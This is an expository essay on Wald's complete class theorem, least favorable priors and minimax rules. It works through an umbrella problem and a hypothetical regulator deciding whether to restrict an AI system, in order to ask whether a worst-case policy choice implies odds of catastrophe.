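# Least favorable priors and Wald's complete class theorem: does a minimax choice imply odds?

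## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence disagree over whether to put a probability on it. Some decline to, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Those who decline still have to decide what to do, and one proposal is to choose the policy whose worst result is the least bad, without using probabilities. Critics reply that nobody can avoid using them. In their view, whatever its ministers say, a government that spends heavily to prevent a catastrophe acts as if it thought the catastrophe fairly probable, and one that spends nothing acts as if it thought the catastrophe improbable.

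The strongest mathematical support for that reply comes from statistical decision theory, which treats drawing a conclusion from data as a choice that can lead to losses. Its founder, Abraham Wald (1902–1950), proved that, under stated conditions, any plan that no other plan beats in every possible state of the world is the best plan for someone who holds some probability distribution over those states. A companion result pairs the plan that guards against the worst case with an especially unhelpful distribution. Where these theorems apply, a person who guards against the worst case and a person who has suitable odds in mind can make the same choice. Whether the first person thereby has odds too is a harder question, and stating it precisely requires some vocabulary.

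### The vocabulary, with an umbrella

In a 1951 review of Wald's work, the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the theory with the problem of whether to carry an umbrella (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). The same problem, with made-up numbers, is enough to define every term.

A *state* is one way the world might be, settled before the choice but unknown to the chooser. Here the two states are that it will rain this afternoon and that it will stay dry. An *action* is something the chooser can do, here carrying the umbrella or leaving it at home. A *loss* is a number for how bad an action's result is in a given state. Suppose that carrying the umbrella is a nuisance with a loss of 1 in either state, and that leaving it at home has a loss of 0 if it stays dry and 5 if it rains.

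Before leaving, the chooser can look at the sky. Suppose the morning is cloudy on 80% of days that turn wet and on 30% of days that stay dry. A *decision rule* is a plan that fixes an action for each observation, such as "carry it if the sky is cloudy, otherwise leave it". A rule may ignore the sky, or it may be a *randomised rule*, which picks among actions with stated chances, for example by tossing a coin.

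The *risk* of a rule in a state is the rule's expected loss if that state is the true one. If rain is coming, someone who carries an umbrella only when it is cloudy will have it 80% of the time, at a loss of 1, and get wet the other 20%, at a loss of 5. The rule's risk in that state is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. If the day stays dry, its risk is 0.3. This sense of "risk" is narrower than the everyday one, as in "AI risk". Without randomising, the chooser has four rules to pick from.

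| Rule | Risk if it rains | Risk if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1 | 1 |
| Carry only if cloudy | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Never carry | 5 | 0 |
| Carry only if clear | 4.2 | 0.7 |

One rule *dominates* another when it has no higher risk in any state and a lower risk in at least one. The last rule, carrying the umbrella only under a clear sky, is dominated because carrying it only under cloud has a lower risk in both rain and dry weather. A rule that no available rule dominates is *admissible*. The other three rules are admissible. Of any two of them, one has the lower risk in rain and the other has the lower risk in dry weather, so nothing so far favours one of the three over the rest.

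One way to choose among them is to use a *prior*, a probability distribution over the states. Mathematically, a prior is only a set of weights that add up to 1, and nobody has to believe them, although the word suggests a belief held in advance. Each prior gives every rule an average risk, and a *Bayes rule* is a decision rule with the lowest average risk under some prior. (Bayes' theorem is different. It is the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.) If the prior puts rain at 30%, the average risk is 1 for always carrying, 0.75 for carrying under cloud and 1.5 for never carrying, so carrying under cloud is best. At 60% the three averages are 1, 1.2 and 3, so always carrying is best. At 5% never carrying is best.

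We can also choose a rule without a prior. A *minimax rule* makes the highest risk over all the states as low as possible. The highest risks of the three admissible rules are 1, 1.8 and 5, so the minimax rule is to always carry the umbrella. Randomising cannot improve on it, because every action has a loss of at least 1 when it rains.

The *least favorable prior* connects the two ways of choosing. It is a prior for which the best rule's average risk is as high as possible. The name reflects the statistician's point of view. As Wald explained in a 1950 address to the International Congress of Mathematicians, a prior is less favorable when more average risk remains after the best possible response. In the umbrella problem, the best rule's average risk is 0.25 when the chance of rain is 5% and 0.75 when it is 30%. It reaches 1 when the chance is 7/15, or about 47%, and stays there because always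 carrying never has an average risk above 1. Every prior from 7/15 up to certain rain is therefore least favorable.

### Two results and three claims

Wald's main theorem is about complete classes. A *complete class* is a set of rules such that every rule outside it is dominated by one inside it, so anyone choosing a rule can ignore those outside. The first three of the four umbrella rules in the table form a complete class.

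Informally, the complete class theorem is that under suitable conditions the Bayes rules form a complete class. Every rule outside a complete class is dominated by a rule inside it. Since no rule dominates an admissible rule, an admissible rule must be in the class, so there is a prior under which it has the lowest average risk. A related result is that, also under certain conditions, a minimax rule is a Bayes rule under a least favorable prior. The umbrella problem is consistent with both results, since always carrying the umbrella is admissible and minimax, and it has the lowest average risk for anyone who puts the chance of rain at 47% or more.

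For both results, Wald assumed that the chooser can randomise, that losses have an upper limit, and that the cost of gathering evidence grows without limit as observations accumulate. For their strongest form, Wald also assumed that losses vary continuously from state to state and that the set of states is compact, which means roughly that the states do not run off to infinity or towards a missing edge. Without those last two assumptions, there may be no single prior under which the rule is best, only a sequence of priors along which its average risk gets as close as one likes to the lowest possible.

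The claim that a worst-case choice "implies odds" can mean three different things, and the theorems support some of them more than others.

The most modest claim is that a prior can describe the choice, meaning that the chosen rule is best under at least one prior distribution. Wald proved this under certain conditions, so whether it holds in a given case depends on whether those conditions are met.

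A stronger claim is that the prior is unique, so that one could infer a definite probability from the choice. The umbrella example shows that this is not true in general. A person who always carries an umbrella could be acting on a 50% chance of rain, or 70%, or 99%, and the choice would look the same. The choice does give a range, its *implicit odds*, which are the probabilities at which someone who minimises expected loss would make it. Here that range starts at about 47%. The range may be enough for a critic who only wants to show that a policy makes no sense unless the danger is above some level, but it is not enough to attribute a particular probability to the chooser.

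The strongest claim is that the chooser believes the prior. A problem in lecture notes from the University of Washington shows how much this adds. A student has seven minutes to get to class. Walking takes nine, so a student who walks is always two minutes late. The bus takes three minutes in no traffic, six in light traffic, nine in regular traffic and twelve in heavy traffic, so a student who takes it is on time in the first two cases, two minutes late in the third and five minutes late in the fourth. The student can look at the road before deciding, but its appearance is only a rough guide to the traffic. The minimax rule is to walk every day. Under a prior that treats the four traffic conditions as equally probable, the Bayes rule is to take the bus when the road looks clear and walk when it looks busy. The same figures imply that a prior favours walking every day only if it makes heavy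 traffic at least twice as probable as no traffic and light traffic combined. A student who always walks might believe that, or might have no opinion about the traffic and simply want a guarantee of never being more than two minutes late. Both students would walk every day, so their behaviour wouldn't show which of them believed the prior.

In the 1950 address, Wald warned that priors and Bayes rules served "merely as mathematical tools" for stating results about complete classes, and that the theory did not assume that any prior actually existed. Anyone who argues from Wald's theorem to a conclusion about a person's beliefs therefore has to justify the last step separately. The critics may still be right about AI, since a theorem can have implications that its discoverer did not like.

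### Wald's results, 1939 to 1950

Wald came to statistics late, after training as a geometer in Vienna. Politics barred him from an academic post there, so he worked in economics until 1938, when he left Austria for the United States. Within months he was at Columbia University. In a 1939 paper, he treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of the general problem of choosing an action when the state is unknown. Jacob Wolfowitz, his student and collaborator, later called it "probably Wald's most important single paper" (quoted in MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*).

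Wald's 1939 paper already contained much of the theory. Loss, risk, priors, Bayes rules, admissible rules and minimax rules all appear in it, though not always under those names, as Schneeweiss (2005) notes in *Abraham Wald*. So does the least favorable prior, according to the statistician Harold Freeman's entry in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, *Abraham Wald* (2008). Wald also proved that, under certain regularity conditions, a minimax rule has the same risk in every state. The paper lacked the idea of a complete class, as Weigl (2013) points out in the dissertation *Abraham Wald*. It did already show Wald's attitude to priors. Giocoli quotes his reason for introducing one, which was that it "proves to be useful in deducing certain theorems".

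Scholars disagree about how much of this Wald owed to John von Neumann. In a 1928 paper, von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for games between two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences records a difference of opinion over whether Wald's principle of minimising the maximum risk depended on that paper, without settling it. According to Giocoli, Wald knew von Neumann's work well before leaving Europe, so a debt is plausible but not proven. Von Neumann's much better known book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, came out in 1944, five years too late to be the source of Wald's 1939 ideas, though Schneeweiss thinks it certainly influenced the final shape of Wald's theory.

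In 1943, during the war, a US Navy captain complained that the standard tests of new ordnance used far too many shells, when an experienced officer could often see the answer early. Wald responded with a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. Giocoli describes how Wald used prior probabilities to build the test and then proved that it worked without any. In his 1950 address, Wald used these tests as an example of the complete class theorem. He reported that if there are only two states and each observation costs the same, every procedure of any other kind is dominated by some test of this kind.

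Influenced by the game-theory book, Wald published a paper in 1945 on rules that minimise the maximum risk, recasting the decision problem as a game against Nature. The statistician picks a rule, Nature picks the state, and the statistician bears the risk. A prior is then a randomised strategy for Nature, and the least favorable prior is the one that an opponent trying to do harm would use. In a 1950 passage quoted by Giocoli, Wald called it "perhaps not unreasonable" for someone who cannot know the state to behave as if Nature wanted to harm them, though he did not suppose that it did. The game also explains why worst-case and average-case reasoning are connected. Under Wald's conditions, the lowest maximum risk that the statistician can guarantee equals the highest average risk that Nature can force. In the umbrella problem, both equal 1. Wald considered this equality basic for deriving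 the complete class results and otherwise "of no particular intrinsic interest".

The complete class theorem followed in a 1947 paper. Wald credited the first result of this kind to the statistician Erich Lehmann, who had constructed a complete class in a special case shortly before.

The 1947 version made assumptions that many ordinary problems violate, and Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, set out to remove them. One was compactness, which fails even in a textbook problem such as estimating the mean of a bell curve, if the mean could be any number. Wald dropped this condition for observations that take separate values, such as counts, and replaced it with a weaker one for continuous measurements. He also dropped the condition that losses vary continuously with the state. That condition rules out the simplest scoring, 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one.

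Wald's 1950 book, also called *Statistical Decision Functions*, collected the decade's work. In a 1952 assessment that Weigl reproduces, Wolfowitz admired the book but warned that a statistician who tried to apply it to a specific problem would probably be disappointed. Except in special cases, nobody yet had a simple description of the complete classes or a satisfactory general method for finding a minimax rule. Both tasks are much easier when the states and actions are few enough to write in a table.

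## Writing the choice down as a table of losses and risks

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to permit or restrict the release of a new AI system, which is either dangerous or benign. Two actions and two states are enough to show how Wald's results work, and they keep the table small enough to check by hand. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how dangerous any real system is.

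The econometrician Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, describes Wald's procedure as three steps. The chooser first specifies the available actions, the states that might be true and the result of each action in each state, then eliminates the dominated rules, and finally picks one of the remaining rules by some reasonable criterion. Manski has recommended since 2004 that doctors use this procedure to choose treatments based on trial data, and it suits the regulator equally well.

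### Listing the states and setting the losses

| Action | Loss if dangerous | Loss if benign |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | 0 |
| Restrict | 10 | 40 |

Each row can be written as a pair of losses, with the dangerous state first, so Permit is (100, 0) and Restrict is (10, 40). Permitting a dangerous system is the worst outcome. Restricting it reduces the loss to 10 rather than 0, because some of the harm still occurs. Restricting a benign system has a loss of 40 because people go without some of its benefits.

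Dominitz and Manski (2026) point out in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that the theory does not explain how anyone decides which states are possible. It treats every state on the list as possible and everything else as impossible. Savage called the resulting domain a "small world". The economist Mark Machina has suggested that the chooser could add a last state called "none of the above", but it would be hard to fill in the numbers the table requires for that state, because it would be hard to say what any action leads to there.

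When evidence is still to come, each state must specify how probable each observation is, as well as how bad each action would be. Two systems that would do equal harm therefore belong in different states if a safety test would catch one more often than the other.

A state can itself include probabilities. In Manski's medical examples, a state is a pair of illness probabilities, one for each treatment, and the doctor does not know which pair is correct. Similarly, "dangerous" could mean that the system has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, with 100 as the average loss. A regulator who writes that down has still not assigned a probability to the system being dangerous.

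The losses come from outside the theory too. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, proposes that society decide how good or bad each result is and that researchers work out which states are possible. Decision theory takes the preferences behind the losses as given, even if other people find them unethical.

Statisticians often assign losses only to mistakes. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, show that ordinary hypothesis testing fits Wald's framework if a false alarm has one loss, a miss has another and a correct decision has none. The regulator's losses nearly fit this pattern. The loss is 90 higher for permitting a dangerous system than for restricting it, and 40 higher for restricting a benign system than for permitting it. The only difference is that a dangerous system brings a loss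 of at least 10 whatever the regulator chooses. Any error in these losses, or in the list of states, will carry through to every later result.

### From losses to risks

Before deciding, the regulator can run a safety test. It flags a dangerous system with chance 0.8 and a benign one with chance 0.1.

There are two possible test results and two actions to choose from after each, so there are four non-randomised rules. The number of rules grows quickly with the number of possible results. In a problem from the lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, someone sees a ball drawn from one of two urns and has to say which urn it came from. The ball can be red, blue or green, so there are eight rules. A safety test with ten possible grades would give the regulator 1,024 rules.

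One rule is to restrict the system if the test flags it and permit it otherwise. If the system is dangerous, the test has an 80% chance of flagging it, which leads to Restrict and a loss of 10, and a 20% chance of not flagging it, which leads to Permit and a loss of 100. The risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. If the system is benign, the risk is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 0 = 4. The same calculation for the other rules completes the table.

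| Rule | Risk if dangerous | Risk if benign |
|---|---|---|
| Always permit | 100 | 0 |
| Restrict if flagged | 28 | 4 |
| Always restrict | 10 | 40 |
| Permit if flagged | 82 | 36 |

We can check the figures by adding the risks of two rules that always make opposite choices. Whatever the test result, one rule permits and the other restricts, so their risks must add up to 110 if the system is dangerous and 40 if it is benign, as they do for both pairs in the table.

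A rule has no single loss until the test result is known. Wald wanted to compare rules as procedures adopted before seeing the evidence, so he needed to average each rule's loss over the results the test might give. He held the state fixed, so the calculation uses the test's error rates but not a prior. Someone who refuses to say how probable danger is can therefore fill in the whole table.

Using the mean as the score is open to question. The 28 in the table stands for an 80% chance of losing 10 and a 20% chance of losing 100, and a cautious regulator might care about more than the average. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to rely on the mean alone. They suspect that Wald's successors kept using it partly because of the habits of mid-century statisticians and partly because of the prestige of expected utility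 theory. They instead propose comparing the whole distribution of losses. They prefer one rule to another if it is no more likely to produce a loss above any given size in any state, and less likely to produce a loss above some size in at least one state.

For the regulator, this doesn't change which rules are dominated. Manski and Tetenov prove that when each state has only two possible losses, comparing average losses eliminates exactly the same rules as comparing the whole distribution of losses. The choice among the remaining rules could still change. If the system is dangerous, always restricting and restricting only when the test flags it both have a median loss of 10, so a regulator who compared medians would rate the two rules equally in that state.

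### Dropping the dominated rules

Permitting a system only if the test flags it has risks of (82, 36). Restricting if flagged has lower risks in both states, at (28, 4), so the regulator can drop the first rule. None of the other three rules dominates another.

A rule can be dominated even if it ties in one state. In the urn problem, guessing the first urn after a blue or green ball has a risk of 1 if the ball came from that urn and 3.6 if it came from the other. Guessing the first urn after a red or green ball has risks of 2 and 3.6, so nobody has a reason to prefer this second rule. Four of the eight urn rules are dominated.

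Whether one rule dominates another depends only on their chances of error in each state, not on the exact losses. Each state has two possible losses, so a rule's risk there is the smaller loss plus the chance of an error times the extra loss it causes. Restricting if flagged is wrong 20% of the time when the system is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is benign, while permitting if flagged is wrong 80% and 90% of the time. Permitting if flagged would therefore still be dominated if the loss of 100 were a million.

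The list of states matters more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) report that nearly all researchers agree on eliminating dominated actions, but they warn that too short a list makes some undominated actions look dominated, while too long a list makes some dominated actions look undominated. A regulator who listed only the benign state would rule out Restrict. If the regulator instead added a third state, in which the system is dangerous but the test never flags it, permitting if flagged would become admissible. It would always restrict the system in the new state, which restricting if flagged would never do, and when the system is benign it has a lower risk than always restricting.

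### Randomised rules and the risk set

The regulator can also leave part of the choice to chance. Suppose it tosses a fair coin before running the test. If the coin lands heads, it always restricts, and if tails, it restricts only after a flag. The risk is then halfway between 10 and 28, or 19, if the system is dangerous, and halfway between 40 and 4, or 22, if it is benign. This randomised rule has the profile (19, 22).

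The same reasoning works for any two rules and any chances. If the regulator follows rule A with chance *p* and rule B otherwise, then in each state

risk of the mixture = *p* × (risk of A) + (1 − *p*) × (risk of B).

As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the profile moves in a straight line from B's to A's because its entries are averages. Medians would not generally move this way. With a 60% chance of Restrict and a 40% chance of Permit, the median loss from a dangerous system is 10, the same as if the regulator had chosen Restrict outright.

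The coin toss can come after the test instead. A regulator who always restricts a flagged system and tosses a coin over an unflagged one has the same risks of 19 and 22. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* proves that if there are finitely many states, observations and actions, every rule that randomises after the evidence comes in is equivalent to some mixture of rules that do not randomise.

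Tossing a coin clearly helps with some decision problems, though it may seem odd for a public body to do so. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of matching pennies, in which two players each choose left or right, and one of them wins a sum if the choices match and loses the same sum if they differ. If that player picks a side outright, the worst case is losing the sum. Picking with a fair coin gives an average result of zero, whichever side the opponent has picked.

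The risk set contains every risk profile the regulator can achieve, with or without randomising. On a graph with the risk if the system is dangerous on the horizontal axis and the risk if it is benign on the vertical axis, always permit is at (100, 0), restrict if flagged at (28, 4), always restrict at (10, 40), and permit if flagged at (82, 36). Joining these points in order, and the last to the first, gives a parallelogram. The risk set is this parallelogram, including its interior. It is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays within it, because a mixture of two available rules is itself available.

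Lower risks are better, so a move left or down is an improvement if it does not also go up or right. The regulator can make such a move from every point of the parallelogram except those on the two lower-left edges, which meet at restrict if flagged. The points on these two edges are the admissible rules, including randomised ones.

Moving along the long, shallow edge from always permit to restrict if flagged raises the regulator's expected loss by 4 in the benign state and lowers it by 72 in the dangerous one, a reduction of 18 for every 1 added. Moving along the short, steep edge from restrict if flagged to always restrict raises it by 36 in the benign state and lowers it by 18 in the dangerous one, a reduction of only a half for every 1 added.

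A mixture of two admissible rules can be inadmissible. A regulator who ignores the test and tosses a coin between Permit and Restrict has risks of (55, 20), the centre of the parallelogram, and restricting if flagged has lower risk in both states. Without the test, the risk set would shrink to the line segment from (100, 0) to (10, 40), and the same coin toss would be admissible. A perfect test would add a corner at (10, 0), which would dominate every other rule. A regulator who has the real test but cannot randomise can reach only the four corners of the parallelogram.

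### Applying a criterion

Every rule on the lower-left edge is still available, and the theory gives no basis for calling any one of them best. Manski lists three criteria for choosing among them. One is to minimise average risk under a prior, if the chooser has a credible one. Another is minimax, which Manski calls maximin because he counts gains instead of losses.

The last is minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951 because he found Wald's criterion too pessimistic. The regret of an action in a state is its loss minus the lowest loss possible in that state. For the regulator, the regrets are (90, 0) for Permit and (0, 40) for Restrict, which exclude the unavoidable loss of 10. Manski favours this criterion for medical decisions because it measures how far a choice might fall short of the best one.

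Researchers often apply a criterion without first working out which rules are admissible, because that can be hard. Manski and Tetenov note that if only one rule is optimal under the criterion, that rule is admissible. If several rules tie, some of them may be dominated in states to which the criterion gives no weight, such as those with zero probability under the prior.

A prior can enter the procedure only when the chooser picks a criterion, and even then it is optional. If the chooser picks a point on the lower-left edge without using a prior, whether any prior would have led to the same point depends on the slope of the edge there.

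## Finding the priors that support an admissible rule

On the long edge from always permitting to restricting if flagged, the regulator lowers its risk by 18 in the dangerous state for every 1 it adds in the benign one. Someone who minimises average risk would accept that trade if the odds of danger were above 1 to 18, a probability above 1/19, or about 5%. On the short edge, risk in the dangerous state falls by only a half for every 1 added in the benign one, so the trade is worthwhile only if the dangerous state is more than twice as probable as the benign one, a probability above 2/3. The same conversion from slope to probability gives the priors that support any admissible rule.

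### Calculating the supporting priors

Let *p* be the prior probability that the system is dangerous. A rule's average risk is *p* times its risk in the dangerous state plus 1 − *p* times its risk in the benign one. Restricting if flagged has an average risk of 28*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 24*p*.

| Rule | Average risk | Values of *p* for which it is a Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always permit | 100*p* | 0 to 1/19 |
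| Restrict if flagged | 4 + 24*p* | 1/19 to 2/3 |
| Always restrict | 40 − 30*p* | 2/3 to 1 |
| Permit if flagged | 36 + 46*p* | none |

The endpoints are the values of *p* at which neighbouring averages are equal: 100*p* = 4 + 24*p* at *p* = 1/19, and 4 + 24*p* = 40 − 30*p* at *p* = 2/3. We can leave randomised rules out of the comparison because a mixture's average risk lies between the averages of the rules it mixes, so it cannot be lower than all of them.

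The last column lists the priors that support each rule. A regulator that restricts only flagged systems might put the chance of danger at 6% or at 60%. One that restricts every system would have to put it at 67% or higher.

Without a test, the regulator would compare 100*p* with 40 − 30*p*, and the threshold would be 4/13, or about 31%. Restricting an untested system therefore requires much lower odds of danger than restricting a system regardless of its test result. To work out the odds implied by a restriction, an observer has to know what evidence was available to the regulator.

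Bayes' theorem connects the three thresholds. A regulator that starts at 1/19 and sees a flag revises its probability of danger to 4/13, as does one that starts at 2/3 and sees no flag. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves the general result that when there are finitely many actions, choosing the best action under the revised probabilities after each observation gives the lowest average risk of any rule. We can therefore look for supporting priors one observation at a time. For a safety test with ten grades, that takes ten comparisons, instead of the 1,023 needed to compare the rule with every alternative.

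The urn problem in *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* works the same way. The notes calculate how much guessing the first urn raises or lowers the average risk for each colour of ball. From these figures, guessing the first urn is best after a green ball if that urn's prior probability is at least 6/41, after a blue ball if it is at least 6/11, and after a red ball if it is at least 12/17. Someone who guesses the first urn only after a green ball could therefore have any prior for that urn from 6/41 to 6/11, or about 15% to 55%.

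With more than two states, the supporting priors form a region instead of an interval. Suppose the regulator adds a state in which the system is dangerous but the test never flags it. Let *d* be the probability of detectable danger, *h* the probability of hidden danger and *b* the probability that the system is benign. Restricting if flagged is then a Bayes rule when *b* ≤ 18*d* and *d* + 5*h* ≤ 2*b*. If *h* is zero, *d* must be between 1/19 and 2/3, as before. If hidden danger is as probable as detectable danger, the total probability of danger must be between 10% and 40%.

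The extra state makes permitting if flagged admissible, and this rule now has supporting priors too. One of them puts detectable danger at 2%, hidden danger at 48% and a benign system at 50%. Under that prior, permitting if flagged has an average risk of 24.44, just below the 25 for always restricting. A flag would make danger less likely, because hidden danger never causes one.

### Why every admissible rule has a supporting prior

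If there are finitely many states and the chooser can randomise, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule under some prior. The proof uses a hyperplane to separate two sets of risk profiles.

Take an admissible rule with risks *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ in the *k* states. Let Q be the set of all profiles with lower risk than this rule in every state, whether or not any rule can achieve them. For restricting if flagged, whose profile is (28, 4), Q contains every profile with a first risk below 28 and a second risk below 4. No available rule has a profile in Q, because it would dominate the admissible rule. Q and the risk set therefore do not overlap.

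Both sets are convex. Given two convex sets that do not overlap, a result called the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that a straight line fits between them, perhaps touching their edges. (With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent in higher dimensions.) In algebra, there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ, not all zero, such that

*w*₁*q*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*q*ₖ ≤ *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

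for every profile *q* in Q and every profile *s* in the risk set.

None of these weights can be negative. If *w*₁ were negative, multiplying it by a first entry far below zero would give a large positive number. Q contains profiles whose first entry is as far below zero as we like, so the left-hand side could exceed the right-hand side, which contradicts the inequality. Dividing each weight by their total gives the prior, a set of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1.

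The original rule is a Bayes rule under this prior. Q contains profiles as close as we like to the rule's own profile *r*, so the inequality still holds when *r* replaces *q*. No available rule therefore has a lower average risk. In the regulator's problem, the lines through the corner (28, 4) that separate Q from the parallelogram have slopes corresponding to the values of *p* from 1/19 to 2/3.

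The proof uses the chooser's ability to randomise to make the risk set convex. Suppose the regulator could not randomise but had a fifth rule, with risks of (70, 3). None of the other four rules would dominate it, yet it would have no supporting prior. Always permitting has a lower average risk when *p* is below 1/11, and restricting if flagged has a lower one when *p* is above 1/43, so at least one of them beats the fifth rule at every value of *p*. If the regulator could choose between those two rules by tossing a fair coin, its risks would be (64, 2), and this randomised rule would dominate the fifth. Rougier gives this as the reason for widening the set of rules before proving the theorem.

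The proof also requires finitely many states, because with infinitely many the weights may not form an ordinary prior. The risk set need not contain its boundary. Chaganty (1986) notes in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* that this half of the theory places no further conditions on the risk set.

### From admissible rules to a complete class

The Bayes rules form a complete class only if each non-Bayes rule is dominated by some Bayes rule. Some rule must dominate each non-Bayes rule, since otherwise it would be admissible and therefore Bayes. But a third rule might dominate that second one, a fourth might dominate the third, and so on without ever reaching a Bayes rule.

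The chain does end if the risk set is closed (it contains its own edges) and risks cannot fall without limit. These conditions guarantee that, among the achievable profiles at least as good as the dominated rule's in every state, there is one whose risks have the smallest sum. A rule with that profile is admissible, because any rule that dominated it would have a smaller sum. It is therefore a Bayes rule, and it dominates the rule we started with. This completes the proof of the complete class theorem for finitely many states.

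To see what can go wrong without closedness, suppose the regulator can repeat its safety test for free as often as it likes, with independent results, but must eventually decide. More tests bring the achievable risks closer to (10, 0), the risk profile of a perfect test, but no number of tests reaches it. Some rule that uses more tests now dominates restricting after a single flag, and a rule that uses still more dominates that one.

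Only two rules are admissible in this version: always permitting, which is the only rule with no risk in the benign state, and always restricting, which is the only rule with a risk as low as 10 in the dangerous state. They are also the only Bayes rules, each for someone already certain which state is true. Neither dominates restricting after a single flag, so the Bayes rules are not a complete class, and it would be bad advice to tell the regulator to consider only those two. Wald excluded such cases by assuming that the cost of evidence grows without limit.

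A closed risk set is sufficient for the theorem but not always necessary. Chaganty constructs a risk set with a missing edge point for which the admissible rules still form a complete class. He also replaces the usual lower bound on risks with a weaker condition. The regulator's original problem requires neither refinement because its risk set, with one test, two actions and two states, is a parallelogram that includes its edges.

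### When a choice fixes a single probability

Each of the regulator's three admissible non-randomised rules has a range of supporting priors, because many lines can touch a parallelogram at a corner without cutting into it. A mixture of two neighbouring corners lies partway along an edge, where only one line fits. For example, a regulator that tosses a fair coin between always restricting and restricting if flagged has a profile of (19, 22). This is a Bayes rule only if *p* is exactly 2/3, because at any other probability one of the two rules is better than the other and so better than the mixture. In the urn problem, the rule of guessing the first urn after every green ball, some blue balls and no red balls is supported only by the prior 6/11.

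However, at *p* = 2/3 the two rules and every mixture of them have the same average risk, so this prior makes the coin toss as good as any other rule but gives no reason to prefer it to the others in that group.

A smooth edge also has only one supporting line at each point. Suppose the regulator could set the strictness of its conditions at any level *x* from 0 to 1, with a loss of 100(1 − *x*)² if the system is dangerous and 100*x*² if it is benign. If the chance of danger is *p*, the average risk is lowest when *x* equals *p*, so a regulator that chose a strictness of 0.3 would be acting as if the chance of danger were exactly 30%.

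Such an inference is reliable only if the assumed losses are accurate. If the loss from restricting a benign system were twice as high, at 200*x*², the same strictness of 0.3 would imply a probability of about 46%. Inferring a single probability from a real policy therefore depends on the exact shape of a loss curve that nobody is likely to know. The ranges from a table with a few actions also change with the losses, but they at least show that many probabilities fit the choice.

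### When a Bayes rule is dominated

A rule can have a supporting prior and still be inadmissible. Suppose the regulator, with or without its test, could also ban the system along with every product built on it, at a loss of 10 if the system is dangerous and 70 if it is benign. Restrict, with losses of 10 and 40, dominates the ban. But someone certain that the system is dangerous gives no weight to the benign state, the only one in which the two actions' losses differ. For that person, both actions have an average risk of 10 and no rule has a lower one, so the ban is a Bayes rule.

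The proof that every admissible rule has a supporting prior already allowed for this. It used only the fact that no available rule is better than an admissible one in every state, and no available rule is better than the ban in every state either.

Either of two further conditions rules such cases out. One is that there are finitely many states and the prior gives every state positive weight. A rule that dominated the Bayes rule would be better in at least one state and no worse in the others. Since that state has positive weight, the dominating rule would have a lower average risk, which is impossible because the Bayes rule minimizes average risk. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) warns that this argument does not carry over to a continuum of states, where an improvement in a single state may leave the average unchanged.

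The other condition is that the Bayes rule is unique, meaning that no rule with a different profile has the same average risk under the prior. A rule that dominated the Bayes rule would have a different profile and an average risk at least as low, so it would also be a Bayes rule, which contradicts uniqueness. Without the option of a ban, always restricting is the only Bayes rule for someone certain of danger, so it is admissible even though that prior puts no weight on the benign state.

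Rougier states the theorem for finitely many states more neatly, saying that a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule under a prior with positive weight on every state. That is correct for the regulator's original table, where always permitting, for instance, has a supporting prior of 3%. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, cite a textbook theorem that covers every problem with finitely many states whose available rules are all mixtures of finitely many basic ones.

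The neater form fails when the risk set has a curved edge. In the earlier example, a strictness of 0 is admissible because it is the only level with no loss in the benign state. But if danger has any positive probability, a slightly positive strictness has a lower average risk, so the only prior that supports a strictness of 0 is one that assigns danger zero probability.

Priors that give every state positive weight therefore miss some admissible rules, while priors that may include zeros also support some dominated ones. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, identified exactly the admissible rules by replacing the single prior with a short sequence of priors, each of which breaks ties left by the one before.

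Economists meet the same problem when they ask which divisions of welfare leave nobody able to gain without someone else losing. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, prove a version of the result in that setting, with people in place of states and utilities in place of losses. Translated back into risks, it applies to any closed and convex risk set and works as follows:

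1. Keep only the rules with the lowest average risk under the first prior.
2. From those, keep only the rules with the lowest average risk under the second prior, and continue in this way.
3. End with a prior that gives every state positive weight.

A rule is admissible if and only if it survives some sequence of this kind, and the sequence never needs more priors than there are states. The ban ties with Restrict under certainty of danger, but any second prior that gives every state positive weight eliminates the ban. With equal weights, for example, the ban's average loss is 40 and Restrict's is 25. A strictness of 0 survives because it is the single best choice under certainty that the system is benign, which leaves no tie for a second prior to break.

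The order of the priors matters because no advantage under a later prior can make up for a disadvantage under an earlier one. A regulator that insists on a strictness of 0 in effect puts avoiding any loss in the benign state ahead of every reduction in danger, however large. Duanmu and colleagues express a similar idea with a single prior that may give some states infinitesimal weight, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. For every admissible rule, they can find a supporting prior of this kind, provided the rule is compared only with other ordinary rules, and they don't have to assume that the number of states is finite.

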